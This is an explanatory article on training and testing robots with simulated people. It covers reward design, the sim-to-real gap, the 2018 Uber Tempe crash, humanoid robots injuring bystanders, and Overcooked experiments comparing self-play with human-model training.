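# Training robots with human partners in simulation, and what it does for safety

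## How robots learn in simulation, and how people are simulated

Training robots with human partners in simulation means adding simulated people to the virtual world where a robot's control software learns, before the robot meets real people. Engineers do this for robots that will work close to people, such as delivery robots on pavements, arms that pass tools to a co-worker, and household assistants. Engineers can use the simulated people in training, to give the software practice with people, and in testing, to see dangerous behaviour without putting anyone at risk.

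A robot of this kind is an embodied agent, a system that perceives its surroundings, acts in them and then has to deal with the changes it caused. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (Deitke, Batra and colleagues, 2022) contrasts these agents with passive systems, such as software that labels photographs. While a wrong label has no effect on the next photograph, a robot that turns left instead of right sees a different corridor, and a person standing there may step aside, freeze or walk on.

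### Learning from a reward

Reinforcement learning is trial and error guided by a score, called the *reward*. The *policy* is the learned rule that turns what the robot senses into what it does, and it is now usually a neural network. Training changes the policy bit by bit so that the robot collects more reward.

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space*, trained a robot to reach a goal about 15 m away among pedestrians. Ten times a second, the policy receives a map of the ground up to 10 m in each direction, the positions and velocities of up to 20 nearby pedestrians, the position of the goal and its own last command. It outputs a speed and a turning rate. The simulator then moves the robot and the pedestrians forward by a tenth of a second and calculates the reward. The robot gains 5 points for getting within 0.3 m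 of the goal and loses 5 for hitting a pedestrian or ground it cannot cross. Any of these outcomes ends the episode, or run. On all other steps, the robot gets half a point per metre gained towards the goal, minus 0.01 for the time spent, with small deductions for reversing and for jerky turns.

At first the network's 1.6 million adjustable numbers are arbitrary, and the robot performs badly. For each situation the network produces a probability distribution over possible commands, and the simulator draws one at random, so the robot tries different actions. The network also estimates how much reward should follow. The training algorithm then adjusts the numbers so that commands that turn out better than estimated become more likely in similar situations, and those that turn out worse become less likely. Later rewards count for less. With the discount Wang and colleagues chose, 0.99 per step,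 a reward ten seconds (100 steps) away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. A full run took 100 million steps, or about 116 days of non-stop travel at ten steps a second, which the simulator completed in 26 hours on one graphics card.

A robot loses no points for behavior that its reward leaves out. The formula above, for example, has no term for passing uncomfortably close to people. In shorter training runs, Wang and colleagues added a penalty that begins 1.2 m from a pedestrian and grows to 0.1 per step at 0.45 m. Success fell from 91.4% to 85.0% of test episodes, and collisions with pedestrians rose from 4.4% to 11.5%. The robot also spent more time within 1.2 m of people, 0.42 seconds per episode compared with 0.19 without the penalty. The reason is unclear, but penalizing a behavior evidently does not guarantee that the robot will do less of it.

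### Why the learning starts in simulation

The most obvious reason to train robots in simulation is speed. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained walking policies for humanoid robots in 15 minutes on a single graphics card by running thousands of copies of the virtual world in parallel. Simulated falls also don't break hardware. And a policy learns which actions are bad by trying them, which Abeyruwan, Graesser and colleagues (2022), in *i-Sim2Real*, describe as potentially unsafe on a physical robot.

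The drawback of training in simulation is the *sim-to-real gap*, the difference between how a policy performs in simulation and on a real robot. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) define it as the absolute difference between the policy's expected total reward in simulation and in the real world. They call this the "performance gap" and distinguish it from the "reality gap", the difference between the two worlds themselves. Some simulator errors make no difference to a given policy, but a policy can exploit others, achieving an excellent score in simulation and then failing on the real robot, possibly with a person next to it.

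*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) sorts the mismatches between simulation and reality into four kinds: what the agent observes, what its actions do, how the world moves from one state to the next, and what the reward measures. People can cause at least three of these, because a real person looks and moves differently from a simulated one and minds things that the reward left out.

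*MATE* (2026) includes a small experiment that compares simulation with reality when a partner is involved. A humanoid robot picks up a bottle that its partner has set down. In simulation, with another humanoid as the partner, the robot succeeded in 9 of 10 trials. The physical robot, working with a real person who varied the timing and the spot, succeeded in 7 of 10. The difference could be chance. If it isn't, we can't tell whether the change of partner or the change from a simulated to a physical robot caused it, because both changed at once.

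### Six ways to represent a person

A *human model* is the rule or data that determines how a simulated person moves. Human models differ most in whether the simulated person reacts to the robot and whether it can register a force.

| Representation | What moves the figure | Does it react to the robot? | Can it register a force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Nothing | No | No |
| Fixed path | A track set in advance | No | No, though the simulator can flag a touch |
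| Hand-written rule | A formula for avoiding others | Yes, if the formula includes the robot | Usually only a touch |
| Replayed recording | The past movement of a real person | No | Usually only a touch |
| Learned model | A model fitted to human data | Only if the robot's behaviour is one of its inputs | Only with a physical body model |
| Person in the loop | A real person with a keyboard or headset | Yes | The figure might; the person normally feels nothing |

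Simulations used to train robots long had no people in them as a rule. In PointNav, a contest that Deitke and colleagues describe, an agent must find its way to given coordinates in an unfamiliar scanned building. The buildings were empty of people, and the winning entry of 2021 succeeded in 96% of episodes. *Habitat 3.0* (Puig, Undersander and colleagues, 2023), which presents a household simulator with people in it, calls agents trained without people "hermits". It describes the human figures in an earlier simulator, iGibson 2.0, as rigid bodies that follow preset paths. A robot can learn to time its crossing around such a figure, but it cannot learn that its own approach changes what a person does.

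Simulated people can follow rules that make them react to those around them. Under ORCA (optimal reciprocal collision avoidance), each person chooses a velocity that avoids collisions, assuming that everyone else will do their share. In the simulator of *A Hybrid Approach to Indoor Social Navigation* (2025), the simulated people take the robot into account by default, but experimenters can change this setting, which determines whether the robot practises among people who cooperate with it. The social force model, another common rule, pulls each person towards their destination and pushes them away from obstacles and other people.

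Wang and colleagues extracted about 91,000 pedestrian tracks from 33.8 hours of walking-tour videos to replay in simulation. The simulated pedestrians move with real speeds and hesitations, but they steer around the person who held the camera, not the robot, so they keep walking if the robot moves in front of them.

As a learned alternative, they trained Trajectron++, which predicts where pedestrians will go next from up to 2.8 seconds of the pedestrians' and the robot's past movement. However, learned human models do not necessarily react to the robot. *HRIBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of collaboration tests for robot arms, generates human movement with a learned model but runs its disruptive interventions on a fixed schedule, regardless of what the robot does. Human models can also determine what simulated people intend to do, rather than how they move. For example, the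 ten simulated householders in *PACT* (2026) differ in personality traits and routines.

When a person takes part in the simulation, their reactions are real. Participants in *Model of Spatial Human-Agent Interaction with Consideration for Others* (2026) wore headsets and sensor shoes and walked on a treadmill through a virtual field with a robot in the middle. The robot could not knock them over, and people may well be bolder with a virtual robot than with a physical one.

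Nearly all of these simulated people model force poorly. Wang and colleagues, for example, represent pedestrians as 0.25 m discs and count a collision when shapes overlap. *Embodied Human Simulation for Quantitative Design and Analysis of Interactive Robotics* (2026) is an exception. Its simulated person has muscles and bones, learned to walk by imitating motion capture, and responds when a simulated robotic device pushes on it. Its joint angles closely match the recorded walk, which is good evidence that the model is realistic for ordinary walking but very little evidence that it is realistic for a body being struck.

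### Harm, failure and discomfort

Studies of robots among people report "success", "safety" or "collisions", and these labels can make it hard to distinguish physical harm, task failure and discomfort. Physical harm is injury, which depends on force, speed and the part of the body affected. Task failure means the robot did not do its job. Discomfort means a person felt crowded, startled or ignored, perhaps without any contact.

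Liu and colleagues score task success and safety separately, both from 0 to 1, and the two scores can differ widely. GR00T N1.5, a general-purpose robot control model from Nvidia, completed half of the tasks it had to do together with a simulated person and caused no simulated harm, for a safety score of 1.000. When the simulated person interfered instead, success dropped to 0.10 and safety to 0.735, often because the robot carried on with its original plan.

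A collision rate, the share of test episodes in which the robot hits a person, is more closely related to harm but does not measure it, because a graze and a hard blow each count once. The threshold for counting a collision can also be wrong. When Wang and colleagues replayed the path that the camera operator had walked, the simulator recorded pedestrian collisions in 21% of episodes. The operator presumably did not bump into people that often, so position errors in the video and the assumed size of the bodies are more likely explanations.

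Simulations mostly represent discomfort as distance. Wang and colleagues tested their policies in Arena, a separate simulator. The policy trained with social-force pedestrians spent the least time within 1.2 m of people, 8.4 seconds per episode, but hit a pedestrian in 39.4% of episodes. The policy trained on replayed recordings spent 10.6 seconds that close and hit a pedestrian in 13.8%. Episodes that end in a crash leave less time to be near people, which makes the worse policy look better in this comparison. Distance also doesn't capture the manner in which a robot passes people. *Point of View* (2026), a study of how sociable a robot seems as it passes through a group, includes the same path with and without a head nod, a difference that distance would hardly reflect.

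### The case for putting people into the simulation first

The argument runs as follows.

1. Training fits a policy to the situations that it contains, so a policy trained without people, or with unrealistic ones, may fail among real people.
2. People react to robots, which creates situations that an empty world cannot produce.
3. Early trials on real people put those people at risk.
4. Simulated people are enough like real ones for the results to carry over.
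5. Therefore engineers should put people into the simulation first.

Premise 1 has good support. *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025), a review, lists overfitting to training conditions among the field's persistent problems. Agents that practise only with copies of themselves (self-play) tend to falter with human partners. Policies can also overfit to irrelevant details, and *Robots that Collaborate* (2026) altered the partner's image in its training data because a policy might otherwise rely on clothing or skin colour. Training with more varied people also helps directly. When Wang and colleagues used a quarter, then half, then all of their videos, pedestrian collisions fell from 13.5% to 5.0% and then 4.4%, while collisions with fixed obstacles did not fall steadily.

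Real people react to robots, but simulated people who react are not necessarily better training partners. In Arena, where the pedestrians react to the robot, a policy trained with unresponsive recordings succeeded in 81.2% of 160 scenarios, compared with 70.0% for one trained with learned pedestrians and 58.1% for one trained with social-force pedestrians. On a real four-legged robot, the policy trained with recordings succeeded in 19 of 20 trials and the one trained with learned pedestrians in 15. That difference is small, and the encounters were scripted, which limited how much the real people could react. Still, training with pedestrians that react wrongly seems to be worse than training with ones that don't react.

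One response to premise 3 is to make early trials gentler, with speed limits or virtual walls. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that such mechanisms change a robot's behaviour in ways that its policy's training did not cover. The replay-trained policy's only failure on the real robot is consistent with this warning. The hardware limited the robot to 0.5 m/s, well below the speeds typical in training, which left it too little time to get out of somebody's way.

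Premise 4 is the most open to doubt. Abeyruwan and colleagues call the accurate simulation of human behaviour an open problem, and Liu and colleagues say that their benchmark is not a real-world safety evaluation. Recordings do not remove the doubt, because they usually show people interacting with other people rather than robots. Even *VLM-Guided Contact Retargeting and Generative Partner Modeling for Humanoid-Human Interaction* (2026), which prepares a humanoid for close physical contact, uses motion capture of human pairs.

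How closely simulated people must resemble real ones depends on the use. A rough likeness may be enough for training. Liu and colleagues' simulated data raised a real robot arm's success from 3 of 30 trials to 13, though the arm also got more practice of every other kind, so the improvement cannot be credited to the simulated people alone. Safety testing requires a closer likeness because engineers rely on the measured rate itself. Wang and colleagues trained a policy with simulated pedestrians that followed a social-force rule. It hit a pedestrian in 7.6% of test episodes when the pedestrians followed the same rule, and in 21.1% when they moved as filmed people had moved. Pedestrians replayed from film cannot dodge, so 21.1% is not the rate to expect on a street. But an engineer who tested only with the rule-driven pedestrians would have had no reason to suspect that the 7.6% rate depended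 on the rule.

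## Two accidents: the Tempe crash and a falling humanoid

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Footage from China, reported in February 2026, showed a humanoid robot falling over during a show and hitting a man in the nose. Investigators reconstructed the first accident almost second by second. The second is documented by the video and an explanation from a man who says he works for another robot maker. Both explanations involve engineers failing to allow for something people do: crossing a road away from a crosswalk in Tempe, and coming close to a fallen robot in China.

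### How the car lost track of a pedestrian

Uber's software was driving a modified Volvo along a mapped 11.2-mile loop while the operator, an Uber employee, sat at the wheel to supervise. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings on the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

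The software first detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and a goal that depended on the classification. For example, the software normally gave a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It gave an "other" object no goal and predicted that the object would stay where it was. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions.

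The car's own data show what this did to the woman's predicted path.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
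| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

The pedestrian was walking across the road the whole time. Each time the car's software reclassified her, it discarded the evidence that she was moving sideways, and until 1.5 seconds before impact it predicted that she would stay out of the car's path. The car slowed slightly near the end because it was preparing to turn right at the next junction, not in response to her.

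The software never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to the lack of a crosswalk, because the design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians. The software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it could still predict that they would cross if it continuously classified them as pedestrians and could measure their speed.

These rules amount to a human model built into the car rather than into a simulator. The model left out jaywalkers, whom operators told the NTSB they routinely encountered while the software was driving. Uber also trained its operators for such encounters on a closed course, with motorised dummies as pedestrians.

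Even the obvious test, a simulated person crossing between junctions, might not have exposed the problem. If the simulator had always supplied the correct label, "pedestrian", the software could have predicted the crossing from the person's speed, and the car might well have braked. To reproduce the failure, a simulation would have had to include the unstable classification as well as the jaywalker.

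### The last 1.2 seconds and the other causes

The software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact, but the car did not brake hard. Uber had defined an emergency as a situation that required braking at more than 7 m/s², or a rate of change in braking above 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software held back its braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. Uber said it added this delay because false alarms could cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. The software did not warn the operator when the delay began.

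After the delay, the car could brake up to those limits, but only if this would prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. By then, impact was 0.2 seconds away. Removing the delay alone would not have prevented the crash, since at 5 m/s³ the brakes need 1.4 seconds just to reach 7 m/s². The car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

The design also assumed that the operator would be watching the road. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact, looked up about 1 second before it, and began to steer with 0.02 seconds left. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or at least reduce the force of the impact. It named the operator's failure to monitor both the road and the software as the probable cause.

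The NTSB also listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, which is the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one in autumn 2017, and it rarely checked the recordings from the camera that faced the operator. It had also set up the car so that Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Other factors included the pedestrian's decision to cross there, possibly while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

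### Replaying the crash with other software

Uber later ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software, and the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* gives the results. The revised software classified the woman as a pedestrian from 88 m away, 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, and predicted that she would cross in front of the car. It would have started to brake more than 4 seconds before that time, and Uber concluded that this would have prevented the crash.

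By then Uber's software could assign pedestrians the goal of crossing between junctions, and it kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. Uber had also removed the one-second delay and let the car brake even when braking could only soften a collision. It had made other changes too, so the replay cannot show which mattered most. The replay is good evidence that the original sensor data were enough to recognise the danger, but weaker evidence that the new software was safe around jaywalkers in general, because Uber ran the test itself and had made the changes with this crash in mind.

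Volvo simulated its own braking system, which had been switched off at the time of the crash, with 20 combinations of the pedestrian's walking speed and crossing angle. With no reaction from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. But Volvo assumed that its sensors worked ideally and that she walked in a straight line at a constant speed. The assumption about the sensors is generous, since unstable perception was a large part of the failure in Uber's car.

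### The G1 that fell at a show

The robot in the Chinese footage was a G1, a humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree. As Futurism describes the video, the robot lost its balance in front of a crowd, and a man who appeared to be its operator tried to grab it to stop it from tipping over. The robot thrashed its limbs as it hit the ground. It hit the man in the nose, and he later squatted on the ground, bleeding.

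The explanation comes from Eren Chen, who shared the footage and claims to work for Booster Robotics, another humanoid maker. He wrote that existing learned policies train the robot "to do whatever it takes to stand up after a fall". Futurism finds this plausible because other videos show falling G1s thrashing "often — but not always". The article contains no reply from Unitree.

The first part of Chen's claim, that a learned recovery policy was running when the robot kicked the man, is uncertain. In *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots*, He, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested the get-up routine that came with the G1 and found that it followed a hand-crafted movement, worked only when the robot lay on its back, and took nearly 11 seconds. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) likewise describes the default routine as a hard-coded sequence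 of joint positions. Thrashing does not sound much like either description. Unitree may have changed its software by the time of the show, or the performers may have installed their own. The policy for the performance may also have kept running after the fall, in a position that was not part of its training.

Some learned policies for this robot make it get up without being told to. In *Unified Walking, Running, and Recovery for Humanoids via State-Dependent Adversarial Motion Priors*, Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) gave a G1 a single policy for walking, running and recovering from falls, with no command to switch between them. A person who reaches for a fallen robot with such a policy may have no warning before it moves.

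### What the rewards for getting up count

Chen also claims that the training rewards standing up and ignores everything else. He and his colleagues publish their full reward, so readers can check this for one policy. The first stage of training searched for any movement that got the robot onto its feet, and the second taught the robot to follow a slower version of that movement.

| What the reward counts | Weight, first stage | Weight, second stage |
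|---|---|---|
| Height of the trunk and of the head | 5 each | None |
| Trunk higher than one step earlier | 1 | None |
| Standing on the feet | 2.5 | None |
| Increasing force on the feet | 1 | None |
| Upright body | 0.25 | None |
| Feet close to the ground | 2.5 | None |
| Matching the slowed-down movement | None | 8 |
| Asymmetry between left and right; use of the waist | −1 each | None |
| Joint beyond its position limit | −5 | −5 |
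| Motor beyond its torque (turning force) limit | −0.1 | −5 |
| Abrupt change of command | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Trunk speed and rotation | −0.1 each | −0.1 each |
| Joint speed | −0.0001 | −0.001 |
| Foot spacing | 2 | 2 |
| Tilted feet | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Slipping feet | −1 | None |
| Termination of the episode | −500 | −50 |
| Contact with a person | None | None |

The remaining terms penalize energy use, torque and acceleration, straying from the default posture once the robot is nearly up, and exceeding separate limits on the ankles and upper body. A second policy rolls the robot onto its back and has its own task reward for turning the body the right way up. Neither list includes a term for contact with a bystander.

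"Whatever it takes" is a fair description of the first stage of training, in which the robot learned to stand up in less than a second. He and colleagues call that movement "fast but unsafe" and slowed it down eightfold before the second stage so that the hardware could carry it out. On the real robot, the final policy took about 6 seconds. A slower leg also hits a bystander less hard, so the claim fits the final policy less well than the first stage.

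He and colleagues report "safety" scores, but these concern the robot's motors and joints. The torque score starts at 1 and falls as average torque rises relative to each motor's limit, and as a larger share of readings exceeds 80% of that limit. A robot could kick someone at moderate torque and still score well.

Other work on falling and recovery has similar priorities. In *Learning Humanoid Standing-up Control across Diverse Postures* (2025), Huang, Ren and colleagues sort their rewards into four groups: getting up, the style of the movement, its regularity, and staying upright afterwards. They found that with rewards alone, the robot tends to learn "violent and jerky motions", including hitting the ground hard and bouncing. So they limited the size of each command, tightening the limit during training, and smoothed the movement. *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement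 Learning for Humanoid Recovery* (2026) adds rewards based on the robot's centre of mass and momentum, so that the policy learns how close the robot is to an unavoidable fall.

Research on safe falling usually aims to protect the robot. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) aims to reduce breakage because a robot with one broken part has to stop work and wait for repair. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeFall*, penalise the force on each body part according to its replacement cost and importance. The head and hands have a penalty weight of 1,000, the shins and shoulders 1, and the torso, thighs and elbows 0.5. A shin that hits a person therefore incurs a thousandth of the penalty of a hand that hits the floor equally hard. Landing on a person could even incur a smaller penalty than landing on concrete, because a soft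 body reduces the force.

A recovery reward can also take the surroundings into account without protecting the people in them. *ROOF* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained a G1 to get up from under furniture, rewarding it for reducing its overlap with the obstacle. The real robot succeeded in 95 of 150 attempts, and in one scene it tipped an equipment case aside to get up. The same reward would favour pushing aside a person bending over the robot, unless a further term distinguished people from objects.

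### A kick that costs nothing

An example with invented numbers shows how rewards like these can produce a kick. Suppose a fallen robot gets 10 points for standing up and loses 1 point for each second on the ground. It can swing its legs and be up in 2 seconds, which earns 8 points, or keep its legs close and take 6 seconds, which earns 4. Training will favour the swing. In an empty scene the swinging leg hits nothing, so the robot loses no points for kicking.

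Now we add a penalty of 20 points for kicking a person, and assume that the swing always hits anyone within reach and the slow movement never does.

| Training scene | Average score, fast swing | Average score, slow movement |
|---|---|---|
| No person, no penalty | 8 | 4 |
| No person, penalty of 20 | 8 | 4 |
| Person within reach in 10% of episodes, penalty of 20 | 6 | 4 |
| Person within reach in 50% of episodes, penalty of 20 | −2 | 4 |

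The penalty alone has no effect in an empty scene, because nothing triggers it. With people present in 10% of episodes, the swing loses some of its advantage but still scores higher on average than the slow movement, so the trained robot would kick everyone who came within reach. For the slow movement to score higher, people would have to be within reach in more than 20% of episodes, or the penalty would have to be larger, exceeding 40 points if people are present in 10% of episodes.

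A robot that could detect people would do better still. It could swing its legs when alone and move slowly when someone was near, averaging 7.6 points in the 10% case. The policies of He and colleagues and of Huang and colleagues could not learn to do this, because they sense only the robot's own tilt, rotation and joints. A penalty for kicking people can only make all their recoveries gentler, whether or not anyone is there.

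How the simulated people move also matters. The man at the show was hit after reaching for the robot. Simulated bystanders who always kept 2 m away would never be within reach, so training with them would give the same result as training in an empty room. Real training is also less predictable than this arithmetic. When Wang and colleagues tried the penalty for passing close to pedestrians, collisions went up. A flat penalty is also the same however hard the contact is, whereas safety standards limit contact force.

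### A kick that was part of the routine

On 1 June 2026, a G1 kicked a boy in the stomach at a Children's Day event in the botanical garden of Urumqi, in north-western China. *Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu* (Kowal, 2026), an article in the Polish technology magazine CHIP, reports that the robot was performing a pre-programmed kung-fu routine and the boy happened to be in the way. The organisers said he was not seriously injured and did not need hospital treatment.

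Here the robot seems to have done what it was supposed to do. The kick was part of the show, so better training in balance or recovery would not obviously have helped, whether or not a person was steering the robot by remote control. A policy that detected people and interrupted the routine might have prevented the injury, but only if it worked every time. Keeping the audience out of reach of a robot that weighs more than 30 kg would have prevented it without any new software. Distance would do less to prevent the accident with the falling robot, because whoever looks after a robot will be tempted to catch it.

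### Why incidents do not give an injury rate

Kowal also mentions a humanoid that hit a child in the face during a dance show in March 2026, and Futurism describes a G1 that kicked a man in the groin while imitating his movements. We can't tell from these reports how often such injuries happen, because nobody has published how many hours humanoids spend within reach of people. Four injuries in 10,000 hours would be alarming, but four in 10 million hours would be much less so. The number of injuries is also uncertain, because a bruise that nobody filmed is unlikely to reach the news.

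One accident is too few to estimate a rate precisely, even when the distance driven is known. Uber's cars had travelled the Tempe route about 50,000 times, or some 560,000 miles if each trip was a full loop. The 95% confidence interval for one death in that distance runs from about one per 100,000 miles to one per 22 million. The true rate for Uber's testing was probably lower than one per 560,000 miles, because this calculation counts only the route where the crash happened.

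A record without injuries can mislead in the opposite direction. Between September 2016 and the crash, the NTSB counted 37 other crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car, and in two a passing pedestrian vandalised it. The test car hit something in only two, a bent bollard in one and a parked car in the other. None of these incidents suggested that the software had a problem with jaywalkers, though the operators routinely encountered them.

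## Overcooked: agents trained with copies of themselves

Experiments can show how a robot would have behaved if it had trained with other partners, which accident reports cannot. Many researchers run these experiments in a cooking game, a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built it for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, to find out whether agents that train without people can work with them. The agents are software characters rather than robots, so researchers can easily train them with different partners and then pair them with real people.

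### The kitchens and the shared score

In Overcooked, two players move around a grid and make soup. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Each soup earns both players 20 points, whoever did the work. At each step, a player can move in one of four directions, wait, or interact with the square in front, for example to pick up an onion. When two players walk into each other, neither moves, and they lose only time.

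Each of the five kitchens poses a different problem.

| Kitchen | Layout | What the players must work out |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | One small room | How to keep out of each other's way |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Two areas, one better for filling pots and one for delivering soup | Who should do which job |
| Coordination Ring | A narrow loop | Which way round to walk |
| Forced Coordination | Two areas, neither with everything | How to pass things across, since neither player can serve soup alone |
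| Counter Circuit | A longer loop around a counter | That passing onions over the counter beats carrying them |

### Training with a copy or with a human model

Carroll and colleagues trained some agents by self-play, in which each agent cooked with a copy of itself. They trained others in groups of three, repeatedly replacing the worst agent with an altered copy of the best.

For comparison, the researchers trained agents with a model of a human player. They recorded pairs of people playing online, discarded the poorest games and kept 12 to 17 per kitchen. They then used behaviour cloning, which here meant training a small neural network to predict a player's next action from information such as the positions of the other player, the nearest onion and the pots. The model reacts to its partner's position but, unlike a person, does not learn during a game. It sometimes got stuck, so the researchers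 made it act at random after three steps in the same place.

The researchers split the recordings in half and fitted a model to each half, one for training and one for testing. In the first three kitchens, most of the models played about as well as an average person. In the other two, Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, they played much worse.

An agent trained with a competent human model unexpectedly tended to leave the cooking to the model and still collect the shared reward. In every kitchen except Forced Coordination, Carroll and colleagues therefore started training with self-play and gradually brought in the human model.

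### Scores with copies, models and people

The self-play agents scored very well with their copies. When paired with the test model, they struggled to score even as well as the other human model, which only imitates people. Part of the drop was unavoidable, because the test model plays worse than a trained agent. But agents that had trained with a human model did much better with the same partner.

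Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people, each of whom played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agents trained with a human model scored higher than both alternatives in three kitchens and about as high as the better alternative in the other two. Overall, their advantage over self-play was statistically significant (p = 0.01).

The difference was smaller than in simulation, perhaps because people adapt. In Cramped Room, the self-play agents kept to one route to the serving counter even when somebody was in the way, and participants could learn to stay clear of it. In Coordination Ring, the agents usually acted as if their partner would walk in a particular direction. They often collided with people who went the other way, and kept doing so until the person yielded.

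The researchers excluded 41 games from this analysis. In many games, participants hardly tried to cook and watched the agent or got in its way, apparently to see what it would do. With the excluded games included, the advantage over self-play just missed significance (p = 0.06). Leaving out such players is reasonable in a study of teamwork, but a safety test would need to keep them because people will behave this way with real robots too.

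A program that plans with a human model can also do badly when its partner behaves differently from the model. Carroll and colleagues gave a planning program one of the human models, which it used to predict its partner's next moves and choose its own. When they paired the program with the other model, the two often got stuck in loops and earned few points or none. Both acted without any randomness, which made loops more likely, but the program evidently relied on details of the first model that the second did not share.

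### Why competition is more forgiving

Self-play has produced programs that do well against human experts in games such as Go. In these games one player's gain is the other's loss, so an agent that has learned an optimal strategy will do at least as well against a person, on average, as against a copy of itself. Self-play works less well in cooperative games because they lack this guarantee.

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses. A finite game of this kind has a value v, and the first player has an equilibrium strategy that averages at least v against any opponent, including an unexpected one. In rock-paper-scissors, where the value is zero, choosing each move with probability 1/3 breaks even on average against anyone. The guarantee holds only for an exact equilibrium strategy, which training usually just approximates, so a self-play program can still have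 weaknesses.

In a cooperative game, both players receive the same score u(x, y), where x and y are their strategies. At an equilibrium (x*, y*), neither player can raise the score by changing only their own strategy. But if the partner plays a strategy y other than y*, the score u(x*, y) can be arbitrarily low.

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the difference with two small games. In the competitive one, an agent that prepares for the best possible opponent expects 3 points but gets 7 when the human makes a mistake. In the cooperative one, the agent expects the human to help it reach 8 points, but the human makes a mistake and both get 1.

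Competition also makes training more varied. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, point out that a competing copy keeps gaining by exploiting its opponent's weaknesses, so each player keeps facing new challenges. Once two cooperating copies have found a good routine, training gives them no reason to try another.

### A robot in a doorway

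Suppose a robot and a person approach a doorway from opposite sides. They pass smoothly if both keep to their own right or both keep to their own left, and otherwise they block each other. A smooth pass scores 1 and a blocked doorway scores 0.

A robot that always keeps right scores 1 when paired with a copy of itself. With people who keep right with probability p, it scores p on average. Another robot waits to see which side its partner keeps to, then keeps to the same side. It loses a tenth of a point for the delay, so it scores 0.9 with everyone.

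| People who keep right | Always keep right | Watch first |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Watching is better whenever p is below 0.9, but a robot trained by self-play never learns this. It may try watching early on, while its copy still picks sides at random. Once the copy always keeps right, watching only loses the robot a tenth of a point. Testing the robot with its copy would not reveal the problem, because the pair gets a perfect score.

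A penalty for bumping into the other agent would not help. Two copies that both keep right never bump into each other, so they would never trigger it, just as nothing triggers the penalty for kicking in an empty scene.

The result would change if the robot trained with many robots that had learned separately, half of which keep right and half left. Always keeping to one side would then score 0.5 on average, and watching would score 0.9. Training favours watching as long as between 10% and 90% of the partners keep right.

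A robot can learn to watch the person it works with even if the human model it trains with is inaccurate. If 70% of people keep right but the simulated person does so only half the time, the robot still learns to watch which way the person goes. But if the simulated person always does what most people do, it keeps right every time, and the robot learns to keep right too, without learning to watch.

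### Fictitious Co-Play

*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) applied this idea to a version of Overcooked that uses tomatoes instead of onions. Its method, Fictitious Co-Play, has two stages.

1. They train 32 agents separately by self-play, each from a different random starting point, and save three versions of each: untrained, half as good as the final version, and fully trained.
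2. They train a new agent with these partners, drawing one at random for each episode. The partners no longer learn, so the new agent has to adapt to them.

This is called population training. The separate runs give the new agent partners with different habits, such as walking clockwise or anticlockwise, and the saved versions give it partners with different levels of skill.

The new agent did much worse when Strouse and colleagues trained it only with the fully trained partners, leaving out the less skilled ones. Its average deliveries per game fell from 10.6 to 4.7 with a human model and from 8.6 to 1.0 with an untrained partner. Training with more partners helped up to a point. Average deliveries with the human model rose from 8.4 with 4 training partners to 10.6 with 32, but only to 10.8 with 128.

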